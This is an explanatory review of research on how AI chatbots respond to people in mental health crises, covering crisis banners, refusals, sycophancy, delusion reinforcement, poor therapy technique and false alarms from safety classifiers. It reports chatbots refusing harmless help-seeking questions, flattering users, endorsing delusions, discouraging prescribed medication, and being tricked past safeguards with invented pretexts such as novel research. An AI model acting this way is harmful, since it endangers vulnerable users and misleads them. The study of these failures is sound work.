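| Passive (1 scenario) | 2 of 16 | 0 of 16 | 2 of 32 (6%) |

Ramaswamy and colleagues describe the pattern as inverted relative to clinical severity, because a person who has thought of a method is generally in more danger than one who hasn't. The press release from their institution, Mount Sinai, *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), refers to users who described "specific plans", which goes further than the paper's category of patients who had thought of a method.

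The counts are consistent with an inversion, but the evidence for one is weak. All 16 banners in the first row came from one scenario, and all 23 in the second row came from another. The other four scenarios with active thoughts never produced a banner. The classification is also questionable, because the supplement counts the scenario behind the 23 banners as active even though its title includes "passive suicidal ideation". The main text and the supplement also differ on which scenarios involve a method, but those scenarios produced no banners, so the totals are unaffected. With so few scenarios, it is safer to conclude that the banner was erratic.

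In one example, a 27-year-old asks for help after weeks of suicidal thoughts and has a method in mind. The crisis banner appeared all 16 times when the message contained only his symptoms and history. It never appeared when normal blood results were added, although these don't indicate a lower suicide risk.

The first version of the paper based its claim about the banner on this pair. According to the journal's *Peer Review File* (2026), a reviewer asked for more scenarios, and the researchers added five. The new scenarios ruled out the simple explanation that test results suppress the banner. For a patient whose antidepressants had stopped working, the banner appeared 16 times out of 16 with test results and only 7 times without. The same reviewer later objected that the differences between the 16 versions of each case barely affected the outcome, so the number of replies exaggerates how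 much the researchers had tested. The objection was about urgency ratings, but it applies at least as well to the banner, which mostly appeared for all 16 versions or for none.

In both forms of the 27-year-old's case, every reply from ChatGPT Health advised him to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, which the study's physicians considered acceptable. A missing banner therefore did not mean that ChatGPT Health had missed the risk, but it left him without an automatic link to someone he could talk to that night. The researchers did not count crisis numbers in the text of the replies.

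OpenAI responded that the study did not reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health and that it continually updates the model, according to Pulse, a publication for UK doctors. The first point has some support. The study's most publicised result was that ChatGPT Health underestimated 52% of medical emergencies. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of six other models on the original cases, in which the answer format strongly affected how often the models underestimated urgency. On the four asthma and diabetes cases behind the 52% figure, they did so in 17% of replies with the original format, 50% when they answered patient-style messages freely, and 21% when they had to answer the same messages with a single letter.

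Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested neither the banner nor ChatGPT Health itself, so their critique does not refute the banner result. It does raise the possibility that an exam-like message, with headings and a fixed answer format, affected the banner too. The results also cover only three days in January 2026, and OpenAI may have changed the banner since.

### When refusal is the failure

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and a model should refuse if a user asks for help to self-harm. But a person who discloses suicidal thoughts may not be asking for anything dangerous. If the chatbot replies that it cannot discuss the subject, someone who found it hard to raise may not try again.

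In August 2025, Ryan McBain and colleagues at RAND, a US research organisation, published an early test of how ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini respond to 30 questions about suicide, which experts had rated from very low to very high risk. The chatbots' responses matched the experts' ratings at the two extremes, but McBain told PsyPost that responses to intermediate-risk questions varied considerably, as did responses from one chatbot to another.

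According to 404 Media's *ChatGPT Answered 'High Risk' Questions About Suicide, New Study Finds*, ChatGPT directly answered questions in the high-risk category 78% of the time. Yet it was reluctant to answer some harmless questions, including one about good online resources for a person with suicidal thoughts. Someone looking for help could therefore get a less useful answer than someone asking a dangerous question.

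When the chatbots declined, they usually gave generic advice to talk to a friend, a professional or a hotline. ChatGPT consistently gave an old hotline number instead of 988. OpenAI told Euronews (2025) that it trains ChatGPT to encourage people with suicidal thoughts to contact professionals, and was developing automated tools to detect distress more effectively.

These results are now dated, and they concern isolated questions, whereas a conversation that begins innocuously can develop in various directions, as McBain said in The Standard. Newer models seem less likely to refuse outright. In DistressBench, the 25 models scored about the same whether the user's harmful intent was explicit or vague. If explicit intent had led to blanket refusals, the scores would have differed.

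One of those 25 models was an exception, returning an empty reply in 7.5% of conversations, apparently because of a content filter. The filter blocked 34.2% of the conversations in which the user's agitation was escalating but only 0.8% of those about planning suicide. A safety test that counts every refusal as a success would have credited the model for each empty reply.

### Telling a model about the risk, and telling it what to do

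If a model refuses or replies badly because it hasn't understood that a message is about suicide, telling it so should help. In *Risk and Refusal*, Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026) tested this on eight models, mostly small ones that anyone can download, but also GPT-4o mini and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. They used 1,504 posts from a Reddit forum for people with suicidal thoughts, 1,500 social media posts from a dataset on self-harm, and 243 posts about self-harm from X.

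Each model received each post in four ways, which form a two-by-two design:

| | No protocol | With protocol |
|---|---|---|
| **No label** | The post alone | The post and instructions on how to respond |
| **With label** | The post and a description of the risk in it | The post, the description and the instructions |

The label for the Reddit posts listed themes that a classifier had detected, such as loneliness or feeling like a burden. The label for the other two sets identified the post as concerning self-harm. The researchers developed the protocol with clinicians. It had three levels of concern, each with instructions for the model on how to acknowledge the disclosure, check on immediate safety and help the person reach support. The instructions for the lowest level also included a warning against unnecessary escalation.

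Another language model, GPT-5 nano, graded the replies in two ways. It recorded whether the tested model had refused, which included giving only a referral or a generic remark. It also checked for 29 possible problems, such as ignoring the distress, expressing stigma or giving inaccurate information, and flagged any reply with at least one.

When given only the post, only a few models refused often. Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, refused 20.9% to 28.4% of the time, depending on the dataset, while most of the others almost never refused. Flagged replies were far more widespread, ranging from 17.8% to 63.9% across the eight models on the Reddit posts. A model that engaged with the person therefore did not necessarily respond well.

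With the label, models engaged more often, but their replies were not safer. On the Reddit posts, no model had significantly fewer flagged replies with the label, and four had significantly more. Llama 3.1 8B's refusals, for example, fell from 12.9% to 1.2%, while its flagged replies rose from 55.5% to 71.8%. On the X posts, Google's Gemma 3 27B ignored the distress less often with the label, but the share of its replies containing inaccurate information rose from 13.6% to 63.2%. These errors included irrelevant or unreliable sources of support and inappropriate advice to escalate.

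The protocol alone significantly lowered the share of flagged replies in 22 of 24 comparisons (eight models on three datasets) and reduced refusals in the models that had refused most. Using both the label and the protocol lowered the share of flagged replies in all 24 comparisons, to between 1.9% and 3.3% on the Reddit posts, though most of that improvement came from the protocol.

This is compatible with the finding by Li and colleagues that a short warning about the user's state greatly improved replies to implicit messages, because their warning also told the model to respond carefully and their messages were harder to recognise as suicidal. Posts on a forum for people with suicidal thoughts usually leave less to infer, so a label adds little, and the model's difficulty is in choosing what to do next.

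Goel and colleagues also examined the inner workings of six of the models. Their analysis suggests that a suicidal disclosure can set off the same mechanism that makes a model refuse harmful requests. When they suppressed that mechanism in the two models that refused most often, explicit refusals nearly disappeared, but the share of flagged replies rose in five of six comparisons. Training a model only to stop refusing could therefore make its replies worse.

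The very low rates under the protocol probably make it look somewhat more effective than it is. The protocol and the grading checklist describe a good reply in much the same way, so the instructions partly told the models how they would be graded. Each test also ended after a single post and a single reply, before anyone could answer the safety check that the protocol calls for.

### Withdrawing as the disclosures add up

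A chatbot can also pull back from a conversation without refusing to respond. In *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*, 43 US mental health professionals and trainees played five fictional clients in conversations with OLMo-2-32b, the open model that nearly always expressed empathy. In each of seven messages, the client disclosed a different risk factor, such as hopelessness, a past attempt or a stressful event. They worded the disclosures themselves and judged the model's 829 replies.

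Only 14% of the replies invited the person to say more about the problem, and 41% named a specific source of help. As the conversation went on and risk factors accumulated, the model became more likely to acknowledge the risk and less likely to invite the person to continue. For a client who disclosed past self-injury, the researchers estimated that the probability of an invitation had fallen to 0.8% by the seventh reply, 16% of its level in the first.

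Better recognition of risk thus came with a less welcoming response. In clinical practice, recognising risk would call for a more welcoming one, since a clinician needs to hear more to judge the danger. Judd and colleagues warn that users may take the withdrawal as a sign of stigma, particularly those who chose a chatbot because they expected it not to judge them.

The effect may be larger or smaller in other chatbots. The study tested one model, from 2025, and used only five of the 5,040 possible orderings of seven risk factors. A single clinician judged each reply, though the statistical analysis accounted for some clinicians being stricter than others. The researchers assessed the model's replies but not their effect on people in distress. Some of the same team also helped test how six major models respond to crisis disclosures. *Are Large Language Models Clinically Safe in Mental Health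 Crises?*, Sentio University's summary of that test, reports that none of the six met what the researchers regarded as basic clinical safety standards.

### Products sold for mental health

Researchers at Wroclaw Medical University in Poland tested 29 chatbots with a series of messages in which the suicidal risk escalated. Of these, 24 were intended for mental health care and five were general-purpose models, including ChatGPT and Gemini (Scienceline, 2026). The researchers rated each chatbot as adequate, marginal or inadequate, depending on whether and how it intervened, for example by suggesting a crisis hotline.

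*AI in Mental Health Crisis*, a Wroclaw Medical University study published in August 2025, found no chatbot in either group adequate. The result may not hold for current versions, but at the time a mental health label did not guarantee that a product would respond properly to someone in danger.

A verdict of "none adequate" also depends on how strict the test is. In DistressBench, the median model satisfied 71.4% of the weighted items but satisfied every item in only 2.3% of conversations, and the best model did so in 40.4%. Almost any model, including many that would have given the person a number to call, will fail a test that requires it to get everything right.

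## Unsafe advice: agreement, poor therapeutic technique and harmful information

A chatbot can recognise that someone is in distress, reply kindly, include a working phone number, and still give advice that makes the person worse. It may agree with a belief it should question, apply a therapeutic method badly, or supply information that is dangerous for that user. Excessive agreement is probably the hardest of these for users to notice, because most people enjoy being agreed with.

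### Why chatbots agree too readily

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with and validate the user more than the facts warrant. Some of it probably comes from the way developers use human ratings. Commonly, people compare two replies to the same message and choose the better one. Developers train a second model to predict these choices, then train the chatbot to write replies that the second model scores highly. If raters choose the more agreeable reply a little too often, the second model learns to give agreeable replies higher scores. The chatbot then becomes more agreeable in all conversations, including those where the user is wrong or unwell. Raters also judge replies immediately, so their ratings capture little of the harm from bad advice, which may take weeks to appear.

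In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o excessively flattering. The company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how common sycophancy is and how it affects people. They gave 11,587 prompts about personal and social matters to 11 models, including GPT-4o and members of the Claude, Gemini and Llama families. On average, the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. In 2,000 of the prompts, taken from a Reddit forum, the community had judged the writer to be in the wrong, and the models sided with the writer 51% of the time. The models also endorsed 47% of a set of potentially harmful actions, including deception and forgery.

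The 49% figure seems to be a gap in percentage points rather than a ratio, because it matches the average of the results for the three sets of prompts and the human rate on the Reddit posts was zero by design. The rates leave out replies that took no clear side, and on general advice questions a typical model took a clear side less than a third of the time.

The same researchers ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the most realistic one, 800 participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a model that either affirmed their behaviour or disapproved of it. After eight rounds, those who had talked to the affirming model felt about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated its replies as better and were more inclined to use it again. Training a model on those ratings would make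 it more sycophantic.

None of the experiments had a neutral condition, so part of the difference may come from the disapproving model making people doubt themselves. The participants were members of the general public, and the researchers measured their intentions straight afterwards. The results show that agreement influences people, but not how it affects someone with a mental illness.

### How agreement can feed an illness

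Agreement is likely to do more damage when it strengthens whatever keeps a condition going, as repeated reassurance can. For example, a man with health anxiety asks whether his headache could be a tumour, and the chatbot tells him that this is very unlikely. He feels better for an hour, then thinks of a symptom he forgot to mention and asks again. Each answer may be accurate, but the routine teaches him that he cannot tolerate doubt without an answer. A therapist would gradually stop answering and help him live with the uncertainty. A friend would eventually get tired of the question, but a chatbot will keep answering it. Peart and colleagues cite interview research in which some users said that a chatbot's follow-up questions led them back to the same worries and made conversations hard to end.

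In mania, a state of abnormally high energy and mood, people often sleep very little and make grand plans. Encouragement can make the plans seem sound and treatment seem unnecessary. Someone with a delusion, a fixed false belief, may look for confirmation, which a sycophantic chatbot can provide at any hour. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, propose that the danger arises when a user's existing vulnerability and pattern of use combine with a model's sycophancy and hallucinations, which are fluent statements with no basis in the model's input or in fact. The user can then mistake an invented detail for new evidence of the belief.

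*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties with no psychiatric history who became manic after heavy use of several recreational drugs. He barely slept for a week and held long conversations with GPT-4o about what he took to be a spiritual awakening. The transcript includes some sensible advice, such as getting enough sleep and not leaving his job without a plan, but overall the chatbot affirmed his beliefs, played down the possibility of mania, and discouraged him from taking the antipsychotic that hospital doctors had prescribed. He declined the medicine and said the chatbot's advice had influenced him. Doctors detained him under mental health law, and his care plan barred him from using ChatGPT. He recovered over the following weeks.

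Shah and Morrin consider the drugs the more likely cause of his illness and call any contribution from the chatbot speculative. The chatbot's advice against medication is more worrying, because it could have delayed his treatment whatever the cause. The man later wrote that he had trusted the chatbot because it had been reliable at home and at work for years. When he entered the same prompt into a different model, it suggested that he see a doctor or other health professional.

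### Clinical evidence on chatbots and psychosis

Journalists and some clinicians call such cases "AI psychosis". This isn't an established diagnosis, and *The Parallel Consultation*, a literature review, cautions that the evidence cannot show that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis. Most of that evidence consists of individual cases. For instance, in *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure*, Palaniyappan and Krishnadas (2026) describe a 19-year-old whose first psychosis had improved little after six weeks of medication. During those weeks, he had begun to spend most evenings alone with a chatbot. Social withdrawal is a symptom of psychosis, so his illness could equally explain the chatbot use.

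The best clinical evidence so far comes from Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) searched for mentions of AI in the notes of 215,712 patients who had received mental health care there, covering December 2022 to April 2026. They kept only patients with a diagnosed psychotic disorder and read the remaining notes by hand. In 28 patients (0.013%), the notes described chatbot use that had made psychosis worse. Another 28 had delusions involving AI but no recorded chatbot use, and 17 had used AI for something unrelated, such as finding recipes.

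Of the 28 patients whose psychosis had worsened, 17 (61%) were in their first psychotic episode, compared with 29% of those who only had delusions about AI and 18% of those with unrelated use. The researchers also classified the chatbot's role in each case:

| Role of the chatbot | Patients |
|---|---|
| Worsened existing symptoms by validating distorted ideas | 18 |
| Became the subject of the delusion | 6 |
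| Set off symptoms in a previously healthy person | 3 |
| None of these | 1 |

This fits the idea that chatbots mostly amplify an illness that has already begun. But the notes cannot show whether the illness or the chatbot use came first, and someone may stay up all night with a chatbot because he is already in early psychosis. Clinicians may also ask more questions when a patient first presents, which could inflate the share of first episodes.

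The 0.013% does not measure the risk to chatbot users, because its denominator includes many patients who may never have used a chatbot. A case also counted only if a clinician had heard about the chatbot use and written it down, so the true number of affected patients could well be higher. Of the 28 cases, 24 dated from after the release of GPT-4o in May 2024. That model's sycophancy may have caused harm, but chatbot use and clinicians' awareness of it were also growing over the same period.

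Newer models tend to do better in tests, but not all do. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) used real conversations from 18 people who had experienced delusions and psychological harm while using chatbots, mainly GPT-4o. Each tested model received a conversation up to one of the user's messages and wrote the next reply. Another model checked that reply for 16 behaviours, including delusion-related ones such as endorsing a delusion. GPT-4o showed the delusion-related behaviours 50.3% of the time, GPT-5.4 15.6%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 64.1% and a version of Grok 4.20 about 70%. The makers of all four have since released newer models.

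These rates are far higher than ordinary users would see, because the researchers chose conversations that had already gone wrong. Each model also had to continue from an earlier model's replies, so the test gave no credit to a model that would have redirected the user at the start. The grading model agreed only moderately with human annotators (kappa = 0.57).

Unsafe replies were more common when the model had a long chat history. In one comparison, it failed to discourage self-harm in 30.0% of replies after a user expressed suicidal thoughts, and in 41.1% when it also received 350 earlier messages. People in delusional spirals tend to have long histories. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) identifies flattery about the user's importance, affectionate language and misconceptions about AI sentience as hallmarks of these conversations, and reports that the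 affectionate themes promoted extremely long conversations. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* reports that conversations can drift over days or weeks, so a test that looks for one obviously dangerous reply may miss the problem.

### Poor technique in chatbots that act as therapists

Delusions affect a small minority of users, but many more ask a chatbot to do roughly what a therapist does. Researchers at Brown University followed seven trained peer counsellors for 18 months, from May 2023, while they tried to make language models deliver cognitive behavioural therapy. The counsellors wrote detailed instructions for models such as GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3 Haiku and tested them on themselves in 110 sessions. Three licensed psychologists also reviewed 27 simulated sessions based on public transcripts. From these 137 sessions, Iftikhar, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *How LLM Counselors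 Violate Ethical Standards in Mental Health Practice*, drew up a list of 15 recurring ethical failures in five groups:

| Group | Failures |
|---|---|
| Lack of contextual adaptation | Applying one method rigidly; ignoring the client's own experience |
| Poor therapeutic collaboration | Talking too much; imposing solutions; validating unhealthy beliefs; wrongly blaming clients for their distress |
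| Deceptive empathy | Claiming to understand; posing as a companion |
| Unfair discrimination | Gender bias; cultural bias; religious bias |
| Lack of safety and crisis management | Depending on users to spot errors; handling crises badly; exceeding its competence; cutting off sensitive conversations |

In one simulated session, a client believed her father wished she had never been born. The model's reply treated this as a painful fact. All three psychologists thought the reply had made things worse by reinforcing the belief. The model could not have known whether the belief was true, so telling the client she was wrong would also have been a guess. A cognitive behavioural therapist would have asked what her father had said or done and whether it could have meant something else.

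The peer counsellors could recognise such errors and redirect the model. One of them pointed out that this took knowledge of therapy, which a patient may lack.

The 15 failures are kinds of error that the practitioners noticed, and the list doesn't show how often a client would encounter one. The researchers also didn't test human therapists in the same sessions, and the models date from 2024 or earlier. Some of the failures could easily have disappeared since then, but a later test found several of the same weaknesses in newer models.

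That test, by researchers at the company Sword Health, used a language model to play 50 patients, most of them with depression or anxiety. *MindEval* (Pombal, D'Eon and colleagues, 2025) had 12 models act as the clinician for 20 turns with each patient. Another model graded each whole conversation from 1 to 6 on five aspects of clinical work, following guidelines the researchers wrote with psychologists. Average scores ranged from 2.16 for a small Qwen model to 3.83 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, with GPT-5 at 3.60. All models did worst on communication problems typical of AI, such as wordiness. Scores fell considerably when conversations ran to 40 turns.

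The psychologists' written comments are more informative than the scores. One psychologist wrote that "The AI kept patients in their comfort zone" by removing pressure and avoiding deeper emotional work, which reinforced avoidance. Another comment was that the model fostered dependency by producing every solution without first asking the patient for ideas. A third was critical of a reply that gave a severely depressed patient with little energy four options to choose from.

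The scores should be read with caution. Unlike real patients, the simulated patients shared information quickly and accepted almost any suggestion. The benchmark has no human therapist for comparison, so nobody knows whether a typical therapist would score 4 or 5.5. Psychologists also disagree about what good therapy looks like. The grading model agreed with the four psychologists about as well as they agreed with one another, but that agreement was moderate at best. *How do we understand when AI chatbots fail*, by the therapist and blogger epachesky, reports that the largest disagreements in a separate test, VERA-MH, arose when one clinician saw a high potential for harm in a reply that another considered best practice.

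### What a therapist would do about avoidance

Suppose a woman had a panic attack on a crowded train a month ago and has been paying for taxis since. She tells a chatbot that she can't face the train to a team meeting across town on Thursday and wants help asking her manager whether she can join by video.

A sycophantic chatbot tells her that her fear is completely understandable, praises her for setting a boundary, and writes a persuasive message to her manager. Her manager agrees, and the immediate relief she feels rewards her for staying away. She never finds out what would have happened on the train. By the next meeting, the journey may seem more dangerous than before, and she may start to avoid buses and lifts as well. Someone reading the chatbot's reply would not have seen anything unsafe in it.

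A therapist would also take the fear seriously, but would ask what she thinks will happen if she gets on the train, whether she has seen a doctor about the attack, and whether somebody harassed her, in which case avoiding that train might be sensible. If she turns out to be afraid of another panic attack, the therapist would explain how avoidance keeps the fear going and suggest approaching the train gradually. They might agree that she will stand on the platform for ten minutes, then ride one stop at a quiet time with a friend, then do it alone, and finally take the train at rush hour.

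Before each step, she would write down what she expects to happen, then compare it with what actually happened. She would decide how fast to go. The therapist would also discourage small precautions, such as always standing by the door, because she might think they had kept her safe.

This treatment, called exposure therapy, is uncomfortable by design, so a model that gets high approval ratings for making people feel better straight away is poorly suited to offering it. A chatbot can still write the message, and this one meeting may matter less than her job. But it could also ask whether she has been avoiding other journeys and tell her that there is an effective treatment for this kind of fear.

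### Information that is harmful to the person asking

Advice that may be harmless to one person, such as tips on cutting calories, can seriously endanger someone with an eating disorder. Iftikhar and colleagues recount that in 2023 the US National Eating Disorders Association replaced its human helpline staff with a chatbot called Tessa, then suspended it five days later because it had encouraged unhealthy eating. Everyone who contacted the helpline was likely to be vulnerable to such advice.

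Today's general-purpose chatbots have stronger safeguards, but companies have concentrated them on suicide and self-harm. In 2026, Annika Schoene, Cansu Canca and their colleagues at Northeastern University tested eight popular chatbots in hundreds of conversations about 16 conditions, according to the university's *For most mental health conditions, AI remains a liability, research finds*. The researchers tried to get detailed information that could harm someone with each condition, sometimes stating a harmful purpose and sometimes inventing an innocent one, such as research for a novel.

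Most of the models resisted repeated attempts to bypass their safeguards on suicide and self-harm, topics where Schoene and Canca had earlier found very weak safeguards. Safeguards on eating disorders, substance use, bipolar disorder and postpartum depression were often easy to bypass, in some cases even when the fictional user was a minor. The latest versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek each had a failure rate of 81% on sensitive mental health questions. Claude refused most often, and Grok performed as well as Claude Sonnet.

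The 81% figure comes from deliberate attempts to get around the safeguards, so it is a poor guide to how often ordinary questions lead to harmful answers. Some of the failures are also debatable, because real novelists do research postpartum depression. These objections do less to explain the differences between conditions. Canca said that some models were more guarded about gambling or insomnia than about eating disorders or bipolar disorder, which are more dangerous. The most likely explanation is that the companies wrote policies and trained their models for suicide and self-harm but had not yet done the same for other conditions. If so, the remaining gaps largely reflect the companies' priorities, and a chatbot's good results on suicide tests are weak evidence of how it will treat a user with anorexia.

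### Companion chatbots and teenagers in crisis

The type of product matters at least as much as the topic. *Characteristics and Safety of Consumer Chatbots for Emergent Adolescent Health Concerns* (Brewster, Zahedivash and colleagues, *JAMA Network Open*, 2025) compared 15 companion chatbots with 10 general-purpose ones. A researcher played a teenager in three situations with each chatbot, involving suicidal thoughts, sexual assault and substance use, for a total of 75 conversations. Two paediatricians rated the transcripts without knowing which chatbot had produced them.

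| Rating | General-purpose (30 conversations) | Companion (45 conversations) |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriate response | 83% | 22% |
| Empathetic response | 93% | 42% |
| Recognised the need for further care | 90% | 40% |
| Referred to a specific resource | 73% | 11% |

Companion chatbots scored 51 points lower on empathy than general-purpose chatbots, even though their makers sell them as friends or partners. This may be because many are designed to stay in character, and a character may be cold or cruel. Only 7 of the 15 companion services had a published policy on self-harm content, compared with all 10 general-purpose services.

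Each chatbot had only one conversation per situation, and the researchers analysed the data in the first half of 2025, so the exact percentages are uncertain and may be out of date. These limitations are unlikely to explain a gap this large. It is less clear whether the better group was good enough. In the Science News article *As teens in crisis turn to AI chatbots, simulated chats highlight risks*, Brewster said it was hard to make a general statement about quality because the team had not compared the chatbots with clinicians.

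### Empathy without endorsement

Chatbots should still be supportive, because people in distress often need someone to listen before they can consider advice. Iftikhar and colleagues cite evidence that the quality of the relationship between patient and therapist predicts progress better than the choice of technique. Peart and colleagues summarise controlled studies in which people rated AI replies as more empathetic than human ones. *The AWARE Framework for Assessing Patients' Use of AI* reports preliminary evidence that therapy chatbots such as Woebot and Wysa may help with depression and anxiety. A chatbot that argued with every anxious user would help few of them, and many would stop using it.

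A chatbot can empathize with what a person feels without endorsing what they believe or plan to do. If a man is convinced that his colleagues can read his thoughts, for example, it can say that this must be frightening and ask how he has been sleeping. Helping him work out which colleague started it would endorse the belief. Arguing with him is unlikely to persuade him and may end the conversation. Asking what he has noticed, and whether he has talked to anyone he trusts, lets him feel heard without confirming the belief.

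One of the experiments by Cheng and colleagues supports this distinction. They varied a reply's tone, from warm to machine-like, separately from whether it took the user's side. Replies that took the user's side made participants surer they were right and less willing to make amends, but warmth had no significant effect on either. A developer should therefore be able to reduce sycophancy without making a chatbot cold.

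Warmth may have its own risks, though. The psychologists in the Brown study objected to a program saying "I understand" at all, because it has no experience to draw on and a lonely user may come to depend on it. In SIM-VAIL, a set of tests described by epachesky, changes that made chatbots less likely to enable harm sometimes promoted emotional dependence. Cheng and colleagues found that people often took neutral replies as approval, so a chatbot that only reflects a user's feelings may seem to agree with everything.

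Some chatbots can already validate a wish without encouraging the user to act on it. *How do Artificial Intelligence chatbots respond to questions from adolescent personas* describes tests in which a fictional teenager repeatedly asked how to lose weight quickly. The chatbots validated the wish and then explained why rapid weight loss was not advisable at that age. They typically didn't ask questions, whereas a clinician who heard the same request several times would want to know why the teenager kept making it.

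## Overstated risk: base rates and false alarms

AI systems can also treat someone as suicidal who isn't. This is over-escalation, a crisis response stronger than the person's risk calls for. A nurse who tells a chatbot that her night shift nearly killed her may get a hotline number instead of a reply about her work, and a clinic may call a patient who is in no danger because a tool gave her a high risk score. False alarms are much more common than the tools' published accuracy suggests, because most of the people they screen aren't suicidal.

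### Why an accurate filter is often wrong

A tool's positive predictive value (PPV), the share of its flags that are correct, follows from its sensitivity $Se$, its specificity $Sp$ and the base rate $p$:

$$PPV = \frac{Se \cdot p}{Se \cdot p + (1-Sp)(1-p)}$$

The numerator is the share of all messages that describe a real crisis and set off a flag. The denominator adds the share that set off a flag without describing a crisis. When crises are rare, $1-p$ is close to 1, so the false-alarm rate, even if low, applies to nearly every message.

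*An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (Nelson, Wong and colleagues, 2025) tests a safety classifier from Verily, a health technology company that employs most of the team. The filter is a large language model with detailed instructions to look for any mental health crisis, including abuse, psychosis and eating disorders as well as suicide. The team used language models to write 1,800 messages, half of them describing a crisis, and two clinicians labelled them. The filter's sensitivity was 0.990 and its specificity 0.992, with 891 correct flags and 7 false alarms.

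In real use, far fewer than half of all messages describe a crisis. Suppose that 2% of 100,000 messages do. The filter catches 1,980 of those 2,000 messages, but it also flags 0.8% of the other 98,000, which adds 784 false alarms. Of the 2,764 messages it flags, 1,980 describe a crisis, so the PPV is 0.72.

The researchers then ran the filter on 794 messages from a dataset on suicide and self-harm published by the chipmaker NVIDIA. Sensitivity barely changed, at 0.982, but specificity fell to 0.859. At a 2% base rate, this gives a PPV of about 0.12. The table also includes a base rate of 0.15%, OpenAI's estimate of the share of weekly ChatGPT users who show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.

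| Test that supplied the accuracy | Base rate | Correct flags per 100,000 | False alarms per 100,000 | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verily's own messages | 2% | 1,980 | 784 | 0.72 |
| Verily's own messages | 0.15% | 149 | 799 | 0.16 |
| NVIDIA's messages | 2% | 1,964 | 13,818 | 0.12 |
| NVIDIA's messages | 0.15% | 147 | 14,079 | 0.01 |

The lower specificity is probably more realistic. The safe messages in Verily's own set were about things like appointments, insurance bills and test results, which hardly anyone would mistake for a crisis. The set had no category for people who are miserable, angry or joking about death but in no danger, and those are the people a filter is most likely to flag wrongly.

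Nelson and colleagues ran two general-purpose filters on the same messages. On Verily's set, OpenAI's moderation filter raised one false alarm but caught only 41.9% of the crises. NVIDIA's filter caught 75.9% and raised 220 false alarms. At a 2% base rate, OpenAI's filter would have the highest PPV of the three, about 0.90, but would miss more than half of the crises, so a high PPV alone is a poor reason to choose a filter. The comparison also favours Verily, since the other two companies didn't design their filters to cover all of the same kinds of crisis. On NVIDIA's messages, the three filters' specificities did not differ significantly, and at a 2% base rate all three would have a PPV between 0.12 and 0.15.

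### A filter in daily use

Supportiv, a US company, runs anonymous peer-support group chats, each with a trained human moderator. A classifier reads the messages and alerts the moderator to possible suicidal thoughts. Shukla, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hybrid AI and Human Suicide Detection Within Digital Peer Support*, analysed about 169,000 of these chats from 2024. The classifier flagged 12,602 chats correctly and 14,735 wrongly, and it missed 1,799. Its sensitivity was 87.5%, specificity 90.5% and positive predictive value (PPV) 46%.

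A PPV of 46% is high for a tool with that specificity because the base rate was high. People come to Supportiv because they are struggling, and about 8.5% of the chats involved suicidal thoughts. At a base rate of 2%, about 16% of the same classifier's alerts would be correct. These figures may somewhat overstate the classifier's accuracy, because it was scored against the judgement of moderators who could see its alerts. All the researchers are current or former employees of the company.

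The 2% in the worked example is plausible for a mental health chatbot. According to *Beyond Simulations*, a language model that reviewed 10,000 randomly chosen sessions with the chatbot Ash in December 2025 flagged 224 of them for possible suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Some of these were false alarms. Clinicians read the 68 that Ash's own classifier had not flagged and found no such content in 33.

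A classifier's errors can distort an estimate of the base rate. *Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations* used a language model to sort 620,699 chatbot conversations and classified 0.21% as about mental health under a narrow definition and 4.90% under a broad one. The classifier's specificity was 95%. If that figure applied to the broad definition across the whole dataset, false positives alone would make up about 5% of conversations, roughly the share the classifier flagged in total.

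### Choosing a threshold

Many classifiers give each message or patient a probability of risk, and the developers decide how high it must be before the software acts. Decision theory has a simple rule for this. Let $q$ be the probability that the person is at risk, $C_{miss}$ the cost of doing nothing for someone who is, and $C_{FA}$ the cost of responding to someone who isn't. Responding has an expected cost of $(1-q)\,C_{FA}$ and doing nothing has an expected cost of $q\,C_{miss}$. Responding is therefore the better choice when

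$$q > \frac{C_{FA}}{C_{FA} + C_{miss}}$$

If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for responding is a 1% risk, and if it is 999 times as bad, the threshold is 0.1%. Of the people who just reach a 1% threshold, 99 in 100 will be safe, but responding to all of them is still right if the relative harms and the probabilities are correct.

Most people would consider a death far worse than an unnecessary phone call, so the rule leads designers to accept more false alarms. Shukla and colleagues deliberately tuned their classifier this way, arguing that "false negatives are markedly riskier than false positives" in a crisis. Companies also have a less admirable reason to prefer false alarms, because a death after a missed disclosure can bring a lawsuit and headlines. A user who gets an unwanted crisis message usually just closes the window, so most of the harm from false alarms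 falls on users rather than the company.

A low threshold flags a large part of the population. *Identifying key risk factors for intentional self‐harm, including suicide* describes a model that estimates the 30-day risk of self-harm or suicide for each person in treatment for opioid dependence in New South Wales, Australia. At a threshold of 0.15%, the model flagged an average of 5,160 of 28,000 people each month. A clinic that accepts this threshold treats a miss as roughly 666 times as bad as a false alarm. Even at this threshold, the model's sensitivity was only 0.69, so it would miss about three in ten of those who went on to harm themselves.

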